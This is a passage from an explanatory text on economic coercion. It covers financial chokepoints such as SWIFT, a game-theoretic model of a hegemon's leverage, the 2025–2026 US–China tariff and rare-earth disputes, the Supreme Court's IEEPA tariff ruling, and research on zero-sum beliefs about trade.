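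In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure and worried about Iran's nuclear programme, made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks. Iran's foreign minister later made lifting the financial sanctions a priority in the nuclear negotiations, and the agreement restored Iranian banks' access to SWIFT. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and threatened to penalise SWIFT if it kept serving Iran. The European Union objected, but SWIFT cut off the main Iranian banks again.

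Farrell and Newman add that a state can use a hub on its territory only if it has the laws and agencies to do so. The United States could collect vast amounts of information from internet companies based there, but it had few legal means of ordering them to cut off foreign countries, and it wanted other governments to keep the internet open. In finance, it had the legal means to cut countries off and was willing to use them. Many commodity markets may have no hub to control, because buyers can choose among many suppliers and need no shared network.

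### A model of coercion

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models these ideas with one dominant country, the hegemon. The other governments first choose their policies, such as subsidies for domestic suppliers. The hegemon then threatens to withhold its goods or services from foreign firms unless they meet its demands, which may include money, restrictions on trade with a third country, or political concessions. A firm complies only if doing so costs less than losing access, as in the wheat example.

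Suppose a country gains 9 a year from the hegemon's payment system and would gain 5 from a system of its own. The hegemon can demand up to 4 a year, which leaves the country with 5. If the country spends 1 a year improving its own system so that it is worth 7, the hegemon can demand only 2. The country then keeps 6 instead of 5, even after spending 1 a year on a system it does not use.

Both would do better if the hegemon could bind itself to demand no more than 2.5. The country would keep 6.5 without improving its own system, and the hegemon would get 2.5 instead of 2. Clayton and colleagues therefore argue that a hegemon can benefit from international rules that limit only its own behaviour. On this view, institutions such as GATT serve a powerful state's interests by giving other states reason to believe they can safely depend on it.

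In the full model, a country that withdraws from the shared system makes it less useful to everyone who remains. Each government ignores this harm to others, so together they destroy too much of the gain from trade. In the simplest version, every country withdraws completely, and all end up worse off than they would be without coercion or defences against it. That result depends on the simplifying assumptions, but the incentive to withdraw too far holds more generally.

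How much a hegemon can demand depends heavily on its share of the market. If it controls a share *ω* of a country's foreign supply of some input and withholds it, the effective cost of foreign supply is multiplied by

(1/(1 − *ω*))^(1/(*σ* − 1)),

where *σ* measures how easily buyers can replace one foreign supplier with another. With the values that Clayton and colleagues use, 6 for goods and 1.78 for finance, the formula gives these results:

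| Share the hegemon controls | Cost multiplied by (goods) | Cost multiplied by (finance) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| 85% | 1.5 | 11 |
| 95% | 1.8 | 47 |

The last few percent of supply matter most because they are the buyer's only alternative to the dominant supplier. A country can therefore become much more secure by developing a modest alternative to a near-monopoly, while keeping most of its trade. The exact multiples are less reliable because *σ* is notoriously hard to estimate.

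Using data for 2019, Clayton and colleagues find that finance is an important source of American power, especially if allies such as the euro countries, Britain and Japan join in. Together, America and these allies often supply more than 80 or 90 percent of another country's imported financial services. Almost all of China's power comes from manufacturing. The study's broad categories may hide China's dominance in specific inputs such as rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics.

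Other research suggests that governments act on such calculations. Liu and Yang (2025) find in *International Power* that countries negotiate more with each other when the power to disrupt trade between them increases. When relations worsen, governments adjust their trade to gain more of this power.

### Needing a third party's permission

In the market models, two people who want to trade can do so without anyone else's consent. Secondary sanctions, which penalise foreigners for dealing with a sanctioned country, remove that freedom.

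Suppose a French company and an Iranian customer could gain 10 from a sale, and the French company makes 50 a year from business that depends on American banks. If the United States threatens to end that business, the company will refuse the sale. The two traders can therefore secure 10 if the United States does not interfere and nothing if it does. Excluding the company would also hurt the United States, so it is not obvious whether the traders should expect it to carry out the threat. The same problem, which made characteristic functions unsuitable for deterrence, thus arises in an ordinary sale.

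Edgeworth's remedy of having many traders doesn't solve this problem, because thousands of competing banks offer little protection if they all send payments through the same hub. Threatening a firm may also be easier than threatening its government. A newer paper by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger studies the choice between the two, using the example of an American effort to keep advanced chip-making tools from China.

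Targets have tried to bypass the hubs. Before the First World War, Germany developed wireless telegraphy partly because Britain controlled the undersea cables. After 2018, France, Germany and Britain set up a payment channel for trade with Iran, but it completed only one transaction before they closed it in 2023. The European Union has since adopted an Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law that allows it to retaliate against economic pressure. In *EU Anti-Coercion Trade Governance*, Wolf (2026) complains that the law still lacks clear guidelines on when and how to use countermeasures. A threat to retaliate is less likely to deter other countries if they don't know what would trigger it.

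### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

In early 2025 President Donald Trump declared two national emergencies, one over illegal drugs and the other over trade deficits. As the Supreme Court recounted in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), he responded to the drug emergency with duties of 25% on most Canadian and Mexican imports and 10% on most Chinese imports, and later doubled the Chinese rate. He responded to the trade deficits with "reciprocal" tariffs of at least 10% on imports from every trading partner, with higher rates for dozens of countries. These tariffs applied regardless of existing trade agreements.

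China retaliated, and in less than a week Trump raised the reciprocal rate on its goods from 34% to 84% and then to 125%. Together with the duties he had imposed over drugs, this brought the total on most Chinese goods to 145%. Rates this high stop much of the trade they tax. In the tariff game, a duty of $60 a crate would end B's sales to A and cost each country $450, so it would make sense only as a threat.

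China also had a more effective means of coercion than tariffs, and in April 2025 it tightened export controls on several rare earths. Freymann (2025), in *How to Break China's Minerals Chokehold*, describes purchasing managers in North America, Europe and East Asia scrambling for supplies within weeks. Some factories in industries unrelated to the original dispute considered cutting shifts. Farrell, in *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, quotes a June speech in which Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that China had "cornered the market". Farrell argues that the United States now has to adapt to other countries having chokepoints too.

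The writer and former sanctions official Edward Fishman argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026 that a country needs a near-monopoly to have this kind of coercive power. Nearly 90% of foreign-exchange transactions involve the dollar, and the American company Nvidia has more than 85% of the market for AI chips. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths. American tariffs provide less leverage because exporters can sell to other countries.

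Later in 2025 Trump extended a suspension of the higher reciprocal rates on Chinese goods, and China suspended some of its newer export controls. The two governments may have retreated for several reasons, including China's restrictions on rare earths and the cost of 145% tariffs to American companies. The episode fits poorly with the model of Clayton and colleagues, in which only one country can make threats. When both sides can, the outcome depends on which can hold out longer, as in the brinkmanship models.

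Trump also threatened countries that were not part of the original dispute. He declared an emergency over Cuba and authorised tariffs on any country that supplied it with oil. According to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, he withdrew these tariffs after the Supreme Court's ruling but kept the emergency in force.

On 20 February 2026, the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 does not allow a president to impose tariffs. Small businesses and twelve states had sued over the tariffs. The act lets the president "regulate" imports in an emergency, but the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and no earlier president had used the act to impose a tariff. Other tariffs had a different legal basis, such as the duties on many Chinese goods under the Trade Act of 1974 (Congressional Research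 Service, 2026).

The ruling made it harder for a president to threaten any country overnight with a tariff of any size. It may also have made American promises easier to believe, since a president who cannot raise tariffs at will has less power to break an agreement. But the judges were deciding how the American government divides its powers. Whether the tariffs were fair to China or Canada was not before them, and neither country could have asked them to decide it.

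### The case for the tariffs

The administration argued that large and persistent trade deficits had hollowed out American manufacturing and weakened critical supply chains. Rubio's point about rare earths supports the claim about supply chains. A country that cannot make or buy certain materials in a crisis is easier to coerce, and a company choosing the cheapest supplier has little reason to consider that.

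Economists have several standard replies to the argument about deficits. A country does not lose by running a deficit with another country, just as a barber does not lose by spending more at the grocer's than the grocer spends on haircuts. A country's overall deficit equals the amount by which its investment exceeds its saving, so a tariff that changes neither will reduce exports along with imports. The work of Clayton and colleagues suggests a reply to the argument about supply chains. If most of the danger comes from a few near-monopolies, a government should develop alternatives for those inputs. A tax on every country's goods also penalises the allies who might supply them. The administration later exempted coffee, tea, spices and some fruit from the reciprocal tariffs.

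The goals also conflict. A tariff meant to win concessions has to end when the other side gives in, whereas one meant to revive manufacturing has to last long enough for companies to build factories. A tariff that succeeds in replacing imports raises little revenue. The gain in the tariff game depends on foreign sellers cutting their prices. The Leadership Now Project reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that American consumers had absorbed 22% of the tariffs' cost by June 2025 and would eventually absorb 67% if trends continued. Foreign sellers and American companies would share the other third.

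### Who people think gains from a sale

Some support for tariffs may come from a belief that trade is zero-sum. In *Win–Win Denial* (2021), the psychologists Samuel Johnson, Jiewen Zhang and Frank Keil asked participants about ordinary purchases, which are much simpler than international trade. Participants judged whether each purchase left the buyer and the seller better or worse off. Positive ratings in the table mean better off.

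| Purchase | Average rating for buyer | Average rating for seller | Thought both gained | Thought the seller won and the buyer lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olive oil, $8 | 0.51 | 1.61 | 46.5% | 34.9% |
| Car, $33,000 | −0.02 | 3.09 | 52.3% | 39.5% |
| Chocolate bar, $2 | 0.65 | 1.19 | 46.5% | 27.9% |
| Shirt, $30 | 0.42 | 2.16 | 53.5% | 38.4% |
| Haircut, $15 | 1.10 | 1.92 | 60.5% | 19.8% |

For each purchase, the most common answer was that both sides had gained, but a large minority thought the buyer had lost. Johnson, Zhang and Keil attribute this mainly to two errors. People treat money as wealth itself, as the mercantilists did with gold, and they forget that buyers have reasons for buying. Nothing in the story suggests that Sam overpaid for the car, though it is possible, and people rarely buy olive oil that they value at less than its price.

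*Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences* (Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,400 US residents about whether one group's gains tend to come at another's expense. One question asked whether, in international trade, one country generally makes less money when the other makes more. The survey also asked about respondents' political views and four generations of their families.

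People who thought in more zero-sum terms were more likely to support redistribution and affirmative action, which Democrats tend to favour, but also stricter limits on immigration, which Republicans tend to favour. Chinoy and colleagues trace this outlook partly to experience, including how far a person's family had risen economically and whether their ancestors had been enslaved. The American Economic Association's *How a win–lose mindset affects political and policy preferences* (2026) adds that younger Americans are more zero-sum, which the researchers attribute to slower economic growth during their childhoods. A survey like this can show that family history and beliefs are correlated, but it can't as easily rule out the influence of other things that families pass on.

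Zero-sum beliefs are sometimes correct. If a town's income never grows, anyone who gets a larger share leaves less for the others. Slavery enriched slaveholders by taking from the people they enslaved. Someone whose family lived through either has evidence for a zero-sum view, although that view may mislead them about ordinary purchases, such as a haircut, that benefit both buyer and seller.

States can also be rivals even when trade benefits them both. Suppose that China would lose 50 and the United States 30 if their trade ended. In Nash's theory of threats, bargaining power depends on the difference between these losses, which gives the United States an advantage of 20. Any increase in this advantage weakens China's position by the same amount, so the contest over leverage is zero-sum. But if each country reduced its dependence by 30, the American advantage would still be 20, and together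 they would have given up gains worth 60.
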